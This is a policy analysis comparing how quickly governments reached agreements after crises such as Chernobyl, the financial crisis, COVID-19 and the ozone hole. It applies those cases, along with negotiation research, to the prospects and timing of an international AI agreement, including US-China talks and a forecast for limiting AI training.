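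Wilkinson and colleagues regard the response to the financial crisis as the most successful of the three they studied. All the major economies had suffered at once, experts understood how the crisis had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. They also note that poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

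The comparison with Basel II somewhat overstates how much the crisis sped up Basel III. Negotiators of Basel II had to work out how banks could use their own models to measure risk, while Basel III kept most of that system and raised the requirements. The banks, which had lobbied hard over Basel II, were also in a weak position to object to Basel III after governments had rescued so many of them.

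The committee also saved time by leaving some requirements and decisions for later. It gave banks until 2019 to meet the capital requirements in full. It loosened one rule on cash reserves in 2013, completed another on stable funding in 2014, and did not finish revising the way banks measure risk until December 2017. The European Union began applying most of those 2017 revisions in 2025. Measured from the first proposal to the 2017 revisions, Basel III took eight years, three more than Basel II.

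Basel III is a standard, not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it, though each country had to write it into its own rules. It is therefore a better guide to how fast experts could agree on AI testing standards than to how fast governments could agree on a ban.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for a pandemic treaty. WHO's members opened negotiations on 1 December 2021 and aimed to finish by May 2024. WHO declared the emergency over before then, and the members missed their deadline. In January 2025 the United States left the talks and announced that it was leaving WHO. The remaining members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, three years and five months after negotiations opened.

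They managed this by leaving the hardest subject for an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing", a system in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would provide part of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. The agreement can't open for signature until WHO's members adopt the annex. After that, it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

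Talks on the annex began in July 2025, and members missed their first target of finishing by the World Health Assembly in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish what they had started. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). That month, negotiators were still discussing what to count as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". A few delegations told Ramakrishnan, for *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

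African governments insist that access and benefits carry equal weight. They have proposed that samples and data stay in the country or region they come from, and that manufacturers get access only after signing a contract with WHO to share benefits. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, also describes a disagreement over how much bargaining power this gives them. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that companies may be able to get a pathogen's genetic sequence anyway, but said this is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access.

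The latest round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and ended without an agreed annex, though Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members now aim to have an annex ready for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

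COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl or SARS, so the size of a disaster doesn't determine how fast governments respond. One reason for the delay is that the pandemic also made the terms of an agreement matter more. Poor countries had watched rich ones buy up the first vaccines, and they did not want to promise samples again without a guarantee of something in return. Countries with large drug companies had seen how valuable those companies were. In Fearon's model, negotiations take longer when the possible agreements differ more, and this can cancel out the effect of greater harm from having no agreement.

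Wilkinson and colleagues give more weight to weak institutions and distrust. During COVID-19, governments argued about where the virus came from, many people stopped believing experts, and WHO could not enforce anything. The study treats the pandemic as a warning that even a huge crisis can produce little lasting change.

In 2022 governments began to amend the International Health Regulations, and they adopted the changes on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. The same governments, in the same organization and after the same pandemic, changed an existing agreement in about two years but have not completed a new one in five. The amendments were less ambitious, which must explain part of the difference. They also needed no ratification, because the regulations bind every member that doesn't opt out in time.

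### The Montreal Protocol and the ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its timing only loosely fits the common account that it was a response to the discovery of a hole in that layer over Antarctica.

Chemists warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974. Governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna on 22 March 1985 but could not agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted to cap production. The governments agreed to keep working and to hold a conference on a protocol, if possible in 1987. The British Antarctic Survey published its discovery of the ozone hole eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, so governments had set the timetable before most of them knew the hole existed.

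Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986, and governments signed it on 16 September 1987. By then negotiators knew that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, but not why. Some scientists blamed CFCs, while others suspected air currents or the sun's activity. The computer models that negotiators relied on forecast a slow loss of ozone around the world over many decades, and had not predicted a hole. Researchers were flying instruments through the hole during the Montreal conference, and they announced strong evidence that CFCs were to blame two weeks after it ended.

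Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole still created a sense of danger that made governments more willing to act on incomplete evidence, even though they did not mention it. Both may be right, since negotiators don't always know, or admit, what influenced them. Other changes also helped, such as the 1986 decision by DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, to support international limits.

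The ozone hole had more effect on later revisions to the Montreal Protocol than on the original 1987 text, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. After scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could act quickly because the protocol already included a procedure for tightening its limits.

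The Montreal Protocol is therefore better evidence that governments can agree on moderate limits under uncertainty, and strengthen them when alarming findings arrive, than that crises produce agreements. Nobody had suffered visible harm from the ozone hole, and the talks had started for other reasons.

### How the agreements compare

Each count in the table starts at the event that brought the subject to political leaders' attention. For SARS, that event is WHO's global alert of March 2003, and for COVID-19 it is WHO's emergency declaration of January 2020.

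| Agreement | Shock to agreement | Participation | Depth | Compliance | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | 5 months | wide: 132 states in the notification convention | low | hard to judge, since each state decides what is significant | in force for 40 years |
| Hotline, 1963 | almost 8 months | the two states that mattered | very low | high | still in use |
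| Health regulations, 2005 | 2 years 2 months | almost every state | moderate | mixed | in force, amended in 2024 |
| Basel III, 2010 | 2 years 3 months to the main text | 27 members, copied by many others | high | fairly high, with gaps | in force, with parts delayed or loosened |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 5 years 3 months, annex unfinished | none yet, and the United States is outside | unclear without the annex | – | – |
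| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | no disaster | every state | moderate at first, then high | very high | in force since 1989, repeatedly tightened |

The two quickest agreements are also the shallowest. Negotiators who had only months chose subjects on which nobody had to give up much. Basel III is the exception among the crisis cases because it forced banks to raise a great deal of capital, but negotiators took more than two years to agree on the main text and postponed much of the rest.

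It is even unclear whether countries comply with the notification convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive metal, ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident there. Russia may have had no duty to report anything, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless. The convention lets the country where an accident happens, which has the most reason to keep quiet, decide whether the accident must be reported.

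Basel III also has gaps. In 2014 the Basel Committee found the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant". The United States later eased its rules for medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023.

Six agreements are too few to establish a rule, particularly as most of them are famous because they succeeded. A fairer sample would include crises that led to no agreement, which are harder to find. The Three Mile Island accident would be one of them if nobody had used the resulting guidelines seven years later.

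### Do agreements need a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues write that international regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone" and that governments usually create them after a system has failed. They conclude that rapid progress on AI may be possible only once the consequences of inaction have become unacceptable, and they recommend preparing draft agreements for that moment.

The study's three cases are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. WannaCry was malicious software that locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It locked files at over a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service hospitals. A security researcher stopped it from spreading by buying an internet domain name. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but by the study's own account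 the attack produced very little international governance, because no international body was responsible for the problem. The study also argues that WannaCry clarified which kinds of attack by states are unacceptable, but the United Nations norms it cites date from 2015, two years before the attack.

So only one of the three crises led to strong international rules. This supports the study's more careful finding that responses work best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Because all three cases are crises, they do not support the claim about foresight. To test that claim, researchers would have to start from a list of agreements and count how many followed a disaster.

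The ten arms control agreements described earlier are one such list, though a small one. Only the Partial Test Ban clearly followed a sudden shock. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly did, since Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s added to the pressure for a ban. Governments negotiated SALT I, the Comprehensive Test Ban and New START without a recent disaster. They negotiated the Outer Space Treaty before anyone had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The climate convention of 1992 and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which keeps military bases off the continent, also came about without a recent disaster.

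The word "alone" makes the claim hard to refute, because almost every agreement follows some worrying event. All the nuclear treaties, for example, came after Hiroshima. But if the 1945 bombing explains a treaty signed in 1968, crises explain very little about when governments reach agreements.

Crises could also make agreement much more likely even if most agreements are reached in ordinary times. Suppose that governments have a 5 percent chance of reaching an agreement on some subject in an ordinary year, and a 25 percent chance in each of the two years after a disaster. If a disaster happens once every twenty years, governments would reach an average of 0.9 agreements in the eighteen ordinary years and 0.5 in the two years after the disaster. Agreement would be five times as likely in a year after a disaster, but almost two thirds of agreements would still come in ordinary years, so a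 government that waited for a disaster would miss most of its chances.

One of the study's examples supports this point better than it supports the study's thesis. In 2016, in Kigali, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. The United States and others had a draft ready for years before enough governments would accept it. Wilkinson and colleagues use the case to show the value of a finished text. The draft was useful, but no disaster preceded the agreement, and governments changed their minds for other reasons.

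By contrast, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that willing countries should start building an international AI agency now, without waiting for the United States and China. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN advisory body on AI, write that if governments wait for a crisis, "we will already have failed". They claim that it is almost always cheaper to prevent a disaster than to repair the damage. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and it doesn't explain why governments that have declined to act so far would start.

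In the case histories, the organizations that made quick responses possible already existed, and governments had not always needed a disaster to create them. Governments founded the IAEA to promote and monitor civil nuclear technology, not in response to a reactor accident, though they did create the Basel Committee in response to a bank failure in 1974. But an established organization is not enough if its members disagree about who should pay and who should benefit, as they did at WHO, which was more than seventy years old when COVID-19 appeared.

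## Whether agreements made under time pressure last

Too few agreements have followed disasters to show whether haste makes an agreement less durable. Researchers have studied two related situations with larger samples. Economists and psychologists have had people bargain under deadlines, and political scientists have examined which ceasefires broke down after outsiders pushed for them. Both situations differ from a crisis, but in all three, negotiators have a reason to settle before they have finished arguing.

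### Bargaining against the clock

People who bargain with a deadline tend to settle just before it. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker showed this deadline effect in 1988 in experiments where pairs had a fixed time to agree on how to divide a prize. Agreements bunched in the final seconds, and some pairs ran out of time and got nothing. When the experimenters changed the rules, the terms of the deals changed much more than their timing did. Civil cases also tend to settle late. In one sample, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day itself.

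Negotiators are tempted to wait because they lose nothing by waiting until the deadline passes. Whoever makes the last possible offer can also ask for more, since the other side can only accept it or get nothing. In experiments where the prize shrinks over time, people settle earlier.

Shorter deadlines can make negotiations much more likely to fail. At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs over an imaginary salary budget. One student in each pair had done better on a quiz and could claim two thirds of the money on the basis of past practice, while the other could argue for equal shares. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5 percent with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4 percent with 90 seconds, and 38.1 percent with 45 seconds. Pairs with the shorter deadlines still had time to exchange several offers, and the deals they reached were much the same as those reached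 with ten minutes. Time pressure increased failures most among pairs whose opening proposals were far apart.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies and found that high time pressure generally made people concede more and made agreement more likely. Time pressure had less effect on negotiators' behavior when the talks were complex or the opponent was inflexible, and both conditions are common in talks between governments.

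Time pressure can also affect how good the deal is. Suppose two countries are bargaining over two issues. One values getting its way on the first issue at 8 and on the second at 2, and the other country has the opposite priorities. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. To find the better deal, they have to reveal something about their priorities, which takes time and some trust.

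Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, found that high time pressure led to failed talks and poor deals only when negotiators cared solely about their own results. Cooperative negotiators did well with or without time pressure.

Diplomats also have to answer to the people they represent. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, used a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but both lose badly if neither does. Under time pressure, people negotiating for themselves became less competitive and agreed more often, while people negotiating on behalf of a group became more competitive. The second result is probably more relevant to treaties, because a minister who concedes at the last minute has to defend the concession at home.

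These experiments measure whether people agree and on what terms, but not whether the agreements last, because the experimenter pays out as soon as the bargaining ends and nobody can break the deal.

### Ceasefires that outsiders pushed for

Ceasefires do break down, and researchers can date when fighting resumes. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) found that "unnatural" ceasefires, those brought about by third-party pressure, were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles. Werner and Yuen argue that peace depends mainly on whether the terms match what each side thinks it could win by fighting. If outsiders stop a war early, one side may still expect to do better by fighting again, and monitors or penalties will often be too weak to deter it.

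The kind of pressure seems to matter. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2019) studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires that followed diplomatic pressure tended to break down, while those that followed military pressure lasted longer. Economic pressure made no difference in the long run. These results held when she compared ceasefires that were otherwise as similar as possible. Pechenkina argues that any pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the settlement, but severe pressure also makes another war not worth fighting.

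Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, studied international crises between 1918 and 2001 and concluded that mediation also helps parties reach a deal but can leave them with a less durable one. The mediator's promises and threats make the deal attractive for a while, but later the mediator loses influence or interest, and the parties' demands change. In civil wars, according to a research summary by Peace Science Digest, powerful mediators are best at getting signatures, but agreements last more than twice as long when the mediator's leverage comes from long-standing ties to the country rather than from money or arms. The researcher calls this credibility leverage.

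An agreement made during a crisis might weaken in the same way, because the public alarm that led governments to sign it can fade, as a mediator's pressure can. It should last longer if governments lose something by staying out, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

Researchers disagree about how much the text of a ceasefire affects how long peace lasts. The political scientist Page Fortna found that stronger agreements, with measures such as monitoring and demilitarized zones, made peace last longer. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) extended her data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect. If this finding is right, negotiators who use extra time only to improve the monitoring clauses may not make the peace last much longer.

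### Peace talks with and without deadlines

*Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2010), the most direct study of deadlines, compares 68 rounds of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Pinfari separated practical deadlines, such as an election or an expiring ceasefire, from artificial ones, such as a date set by a mediator. He scored each round from 0 to 1 on time pressure, the intensity and complexity of the conflict, and how broad and durable the agreement was.

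He looked for combinations of features that regularly went with durable agreements, using a measure called consistency:

consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is how fully round i shows the combination and yᵢ is how durable its agreement was. Suppose one round scores 0.8 on the combination and 0.6 on durability, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. The consistency is (0.6 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.86, where 1 would mean no exceptions.

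Pinfari found that broad agreements came about both with and without time pressure. In his main analysis of durable agreements, the only combination of conditions that included time pressure was low pressure in a low-intensity conflict, with a consistency of 0.80. He concluded that deadlines can help negotiators reach a comprehensive deal, but that durable deals are associated with little or no time pressure, especially when the talks are complex.

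His scores only partly support the point about complexity. He separately examined 43 rounds in which both sides had come to see that fighting was not working. Nineteen involved both complex issues and complicated decision-making, for example because a rebel movement had several factions. The combinations they belonged to all had a consistency of at least 0.97, yet 12 of the 19 rounds took place under strong artificial deadlines. They lacked strong practical deadlines, but so did 90 percent of all the rounds he studied, so this explains little. His measure of artificial pressure may also be too broad, because it counted summits in third countries, which made up more than half of the sample, while mediators openly used deadlines in only 15 rounds.

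Pinfari ranks time pressure as the weakest influence in that part of the study. He also found signs that the pattern reverses in intense wars, where some durable agreements came from talks with artificial deadlines.

Pinfari's case studies suggest how unhurried talks can help. In 1997 New Zealand hosted talks on the war in Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, and told the parties there were no deadlines. The islanders' rival factions used the time to agree among themselves before they faced the national government. They signed a peace agreement in 2001, and it has held. But the Dayton talks of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, took three weeks and finished under extreme pressure, and that peace has held too. The Camp David summit of 2000 used much the same method but produced no agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. Pinfari argues that time pressure works in such summits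 only when mediators apply it to a few well-defined disputes.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty can also last without achieving much. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence on treaties in every field. The search covered 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to the study leader's account for Democracy Without Borders, and yielded 224 quantitative studies. The review combined the estimates from the 82 better studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended.

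The researchers also found that enforcement mechanisms might improve treaties in other fields. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend these mechanisms to policymakers but write only that enforcement "could" help. Governments choose whether to include enforcement, and may do so mainly where they already intend to comply. Trade and finance treaties may also succeed partly because trading partners can retaliate, or because governments wanted the changes anyway.

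If enforcement does help, treaties negotiated in a crisis without it may achieve less, even if they last just as long. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions and the 2005 health regulations contain no penalties and are still in force, so a study that measured only how long they had lasted would count them as successes.

### The comparison nobody has made

Hoffman and colleagues did not measure whether treaties negotiated in a crisis do better or worse than others. Reviewers usually sort treaties by features such as subject, enforcement and number of parties, as in the plan for *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. No widely used treaty dataset appears to record whether a crisis started or sped up the negotiations, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how agreements negotiated in a crisis compare with others in participation, depth, compliance or durability.

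Adding that information would help, but a simple comparison could still mislead because crises are more common in areas that governments find hard to manage. Agreements in those areas are likely to be weak whether or not a crisis comes first.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that governments reach 100 agreements, 50 on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Whether or not a crisis came first, 30 percent of the agreements on hard problems last and 70 percent of those on easy problems do. But a crisis comes before 40 of the agreements on hard problems and only 10 of those on easy ones.

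| | Hard problems | Easy problems | Share that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | 12 of 40 last | 7 of 10 last | 38% |
| No crisis | 3 of 10 last | 28 of 40 last | 62% |

Agreements made in a crisis look much less durable here, even though the crises did not weaken them. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing agreements on equally hard subjects, as Pechenkina did with similar ceasefires. But they can match agreements only on what they can measure, and nobody directly measures how badly a government wants a deal.

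A second difficulty is that crises may produce agreements that would not otherwise exist, which makes the share that last a misleading measure even if crises strike at random. Suppose that 100 negotiations in ordinary times lead to 20 agreements, of which 16 last. After a crisis, 100 similar negotiations lead to the same 20 agreements and 30 more, of which 15 last. The share of agreements that last falls from 80 to 62 percent, but the number that last rises from 16 to 31. A government deciding whether to use a crisis to push for a treaty should care about the number. The same caution applies to Werner and Yuen's finding that ceasefires fail more often when outsiders push for them, because without that pressure the war might have continued.

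Most datasets leave out failed talks. Talks that fail after a crisis are especially easy to miss, because a few weeks of hurried calls between ministers may leave no draft or announcement.

The effect of deadlines is also hard to measure because mediators choose when to set them. A mediator may announce a deadline because the parties are already close to a deal, or only after everything else has failed. This can make deadlines look more or less effective than they are. Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments by assigning deadlines themselves, but they can't do so for treaties.

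A better study would start with a list of crises, chosen without regard to what followed, and record every later attempt to reach an agreement. It would then do the same for comparable subjects that had no crisis. Accidents are the best crises to study because their exact timing is partly luck. Governments may already have done some preparation, as they had before Chernobyl, and researchers would still have to account for how much.

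### From ceasefires to technology

Laboratory results probably apply best to real negotiations where they concern how people think and bargain. Negotiators who distrust each other and have little time are likely to miss good trades, whether they are students or diplomats. But practice may reduce the effect. In an experiment published in 2003 by Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauss, people rejected about 60 percent of offers under time pressure and 20 percent without it, and the difference disappeared as they played more rounds.

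The deadlines are less comparable, because a student who misses one gets nothing, whereas governments can usually meet again. World Trade Organization members, for example, missed several target dates for a fisheries agreement but later finished it. A self-imposed deadline for an AI agreement would therefore put less pressure on negotiators than the laboratory deadlines put on students, and would cause fewer permanent failures.

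Outsiders can pressure two small countries into a ceasefire, but no outsider could pressure the United States and China into a technology treaty. The finding is more relevant to smaller countries that join an AI agreement because a larger country threatens to cut off their supply of chips. They would have a reason to leave or cheat once they had another supplier.

Werner and Yuen's explanation applies more widely. An agreement is fragile if one party expects better terms later, and fast technical change makes such expectations common. A government that accepts limits on AI while it is behind may want to renegotiate after it catches up, even if the original text took years to negotiate.

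It is also harder to see when an AI agreement has failed than when a ceasefire has. The agreement could remain in force, with every party obeying it, after better algorithms had made its compute threshold irrelevant.

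## How long an agreement on AI would take

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI. They negotiated it in about the same time as a typical arms control treaty, but it doesn't limit training or provide for inspections, the terms that would probably take the longest to agree on. The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, have begun talks but have not signed an AI treaty with each other.

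### What governments have agreed so far

The binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organization with 46 member states, assigned the drafting to a committee that first met in April 2022. The committee finished the text in March 2024, and the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, two years and five months after the first meeting. The process took five years if counted from September 2019, when an earlier committee started studying the idea of a treaty.

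The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on the first day. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. A year after the signing ceremony, it was still not in force. The convention requires governments to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government decides how to deal with private companies, and the treaty does not cover national defense. China took no part in the talks. The convention is a fair guide to how fast like-minded governments can agree on principles, but it is weak evidence of how fast rivals could agree on limits.

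The United Nations has worked on institutions instead of rules. In September 2024 its members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms, which the General Assembly adopted in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess research and report every year, but they don't tell governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue cover only civilian AI, and neither can bind governments.

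In September 2025 campaigners called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviors of AI that no country would allow. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts backed the call, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. The deadline gave governments about fifteen months, slightly longer than the Mine Ban Convention took. But red lines for AI, unlike a mine ban, would achieve little unless the main powers joined. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines.

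American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks date from Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting reportedly planned for September as the first such talks under the Trump administration.

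When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain.

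Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the week after Bessent's statement, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

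On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because even an officer who spends ten seconds approving a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision. A week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

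| Step | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | talks from April 2022, open for signature from September 2024 | binding on states that ratify it, once in force |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | promised September 2024, terms adopted August 2025 | advisory |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | political statement |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | dialogue agreed May 2026, both announced September 2026 | announced, with few details |
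| US–China understanding on military decisions | November 2026 | described by Bessent in an interview |
| Red lines by the end of 2026 | proposed September 2025 | no agreement |

The talks on autonomous weapons belong to this record too, and after twelve years they have produced no treaty.

The incident channel most resembles the hotline of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum six months after the first American paper, and the United States and China announced their channel four months after agreeing to talk. But the 1963 memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line was working ten weeks later. Almost eight weeks after the September announcement, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but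 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may still have to do most of the work that made the hotline useful.

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI. They already meet often, which should save time. The arrangement also makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for something else, such as looser export controls. But a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well.

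### Guest's forecast

None of these steps would limit the training of AI models. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long an agreement to limit training would take. Under the agreement he considered, the United States, China and other countries would ban training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous aims of its own. They would check compliance through records kept on AI chips and inspections of data centers, and would deny AI chips to countries that did not join.

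Guest used a common forecasting method, starting with an average from past cases and then adjusting it for ways in which AI might differ. To get the average, he chose five reference classes (sets of comparable agreements) and weighted each by how relevant he thought it was. The last column below shows each class's average multiplied by its weight.

| Reference class | Counted from | Counted to | Average (years) | Weight | Contribution |
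|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | start of formal talks | signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | start of formal talks | signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | joining the NPT | entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | first written proposal | signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
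| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | first written proposal | signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| **Weighted average** | | | | | **4.54** |

The inspection agreements have a fifth of the weight but make up two fifths of the total. The NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude one with the IAEA, so that inspectors can check its nuclear material. The treaty allows eighteen months from the start of negotiations. The average of 9.4 years suggests that many countries were late, and a country with little nuclear material could be late without much consequence. A government might likewise sign an AI treaty and then put off letting inspectors in, but that delay would come after signature, and Guest forecasts it separately.

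Without the inspection agreements, the other four classes have 80 percent of the weight, and the average becomes

(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96) / 0.8 ≈ 3.3 years

Their individual averages range only from 2.9 to 3.9 years, so any weighting of them gives a result within that range. The most important decision in this part of the forecast is therefore whether to include the inspection agreements.

The starting points also differ between classes. Guest took the last two classes from Simonelli's data, which count from the first written proposal, usually before formal talks. If he could have counted every class from the opening of formal talks, the average would probably have been below 3.3 years. For the NPT, the choice of starting point changes the negotiating time by about seven years.

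Overlap between the classes also makes the average look too certain. The great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones, and some nuclear treaties appear in more than one class, so Guest had fewer independent cases than the table suggests. He acknowledges this and puts little faith in the spread of his combined data, which runs from 2.1 to 9.4 years. The average also looks too short because all five classes include only agreements that governments eventually concluded. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none.

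He then lowered his estimate from 4.5 years to four, with a 90 percent range of two to eight. His main reason was that leaders who feared a catastrophe would negotiate faster than usual. He kept the adjustment small partly because those leaders might still wait to learn which safeguards worked best. Past crises support his caution, since Chernobyl led quickly to a treaty but COVID-19 did not.

### When the four years begin

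Guest counts his four years from what he calls a risk awareness moment, rather than from today. After that moment, concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. He assumed that officials and the public in both the United States and China would reach that point, and that campaigners would push hard for an agreement.

Even then, he thought the chance of serious negotiations was only about 40 percent. He put the chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to propose at 60 percent, and the chance that serious talks with China would follow if they did at 70 percent. He reached these figures by weighing arguments, since he had no past cases to count.

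Combining the two parts of the forecast gives a less hopeful picture than "four years". Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, in which talks are as likely to take less than half the middle estimate as more than twice it. With a middle estimate of four years and a 90 percent range of two to eight,

chance of signature within t years = 0.4 × Φ(ln(t / 4) / 0.42)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the usual table for converting a distance from the middle into a probability.

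| Years after leaders and public become alarmed | Chance of signature if serious talks happen | Chance of signature overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

By Guest's numbers, the chance of a signed agreement four years after the alarm is about one in five. If the alarm had come in December 2026, the middle estimate for completing a successful negotiation would be the end of 2030. Trump's position in Shenzhen suggests that the American government is not yet alarmed. Guest thought that alarm in one of the two countries might be enough, because that country could offer the other something in return for joining. The forecast doesn't cover when the alarm will come, if it ever does.

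Guest was more optimistic about what happens after signature, giving a 70 percent chance that within six months the agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. Of the ten arms control treaties compared earlier, only the Partial Test Ban and SALT I entered into force that quickly. The superpowers did broadly keep to the SALT II limits for years without ratifying the treaty, but they could watch each other's missiles by satellite. An AI agreement would depend on inspectors and monitored data centers, and a government might not stop training before those were in place.

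Wilkinson and colleagues write that binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from making a crisis worse are "decades away at best". Their forecast sounds far more pessimistic than Guest's, mostly because the two make different assumptions. Wilkinson and colleagues assume the politics of early 2026, which they argue a crisis could change quickly, while Guest's forecast starts after something has changed those politics.

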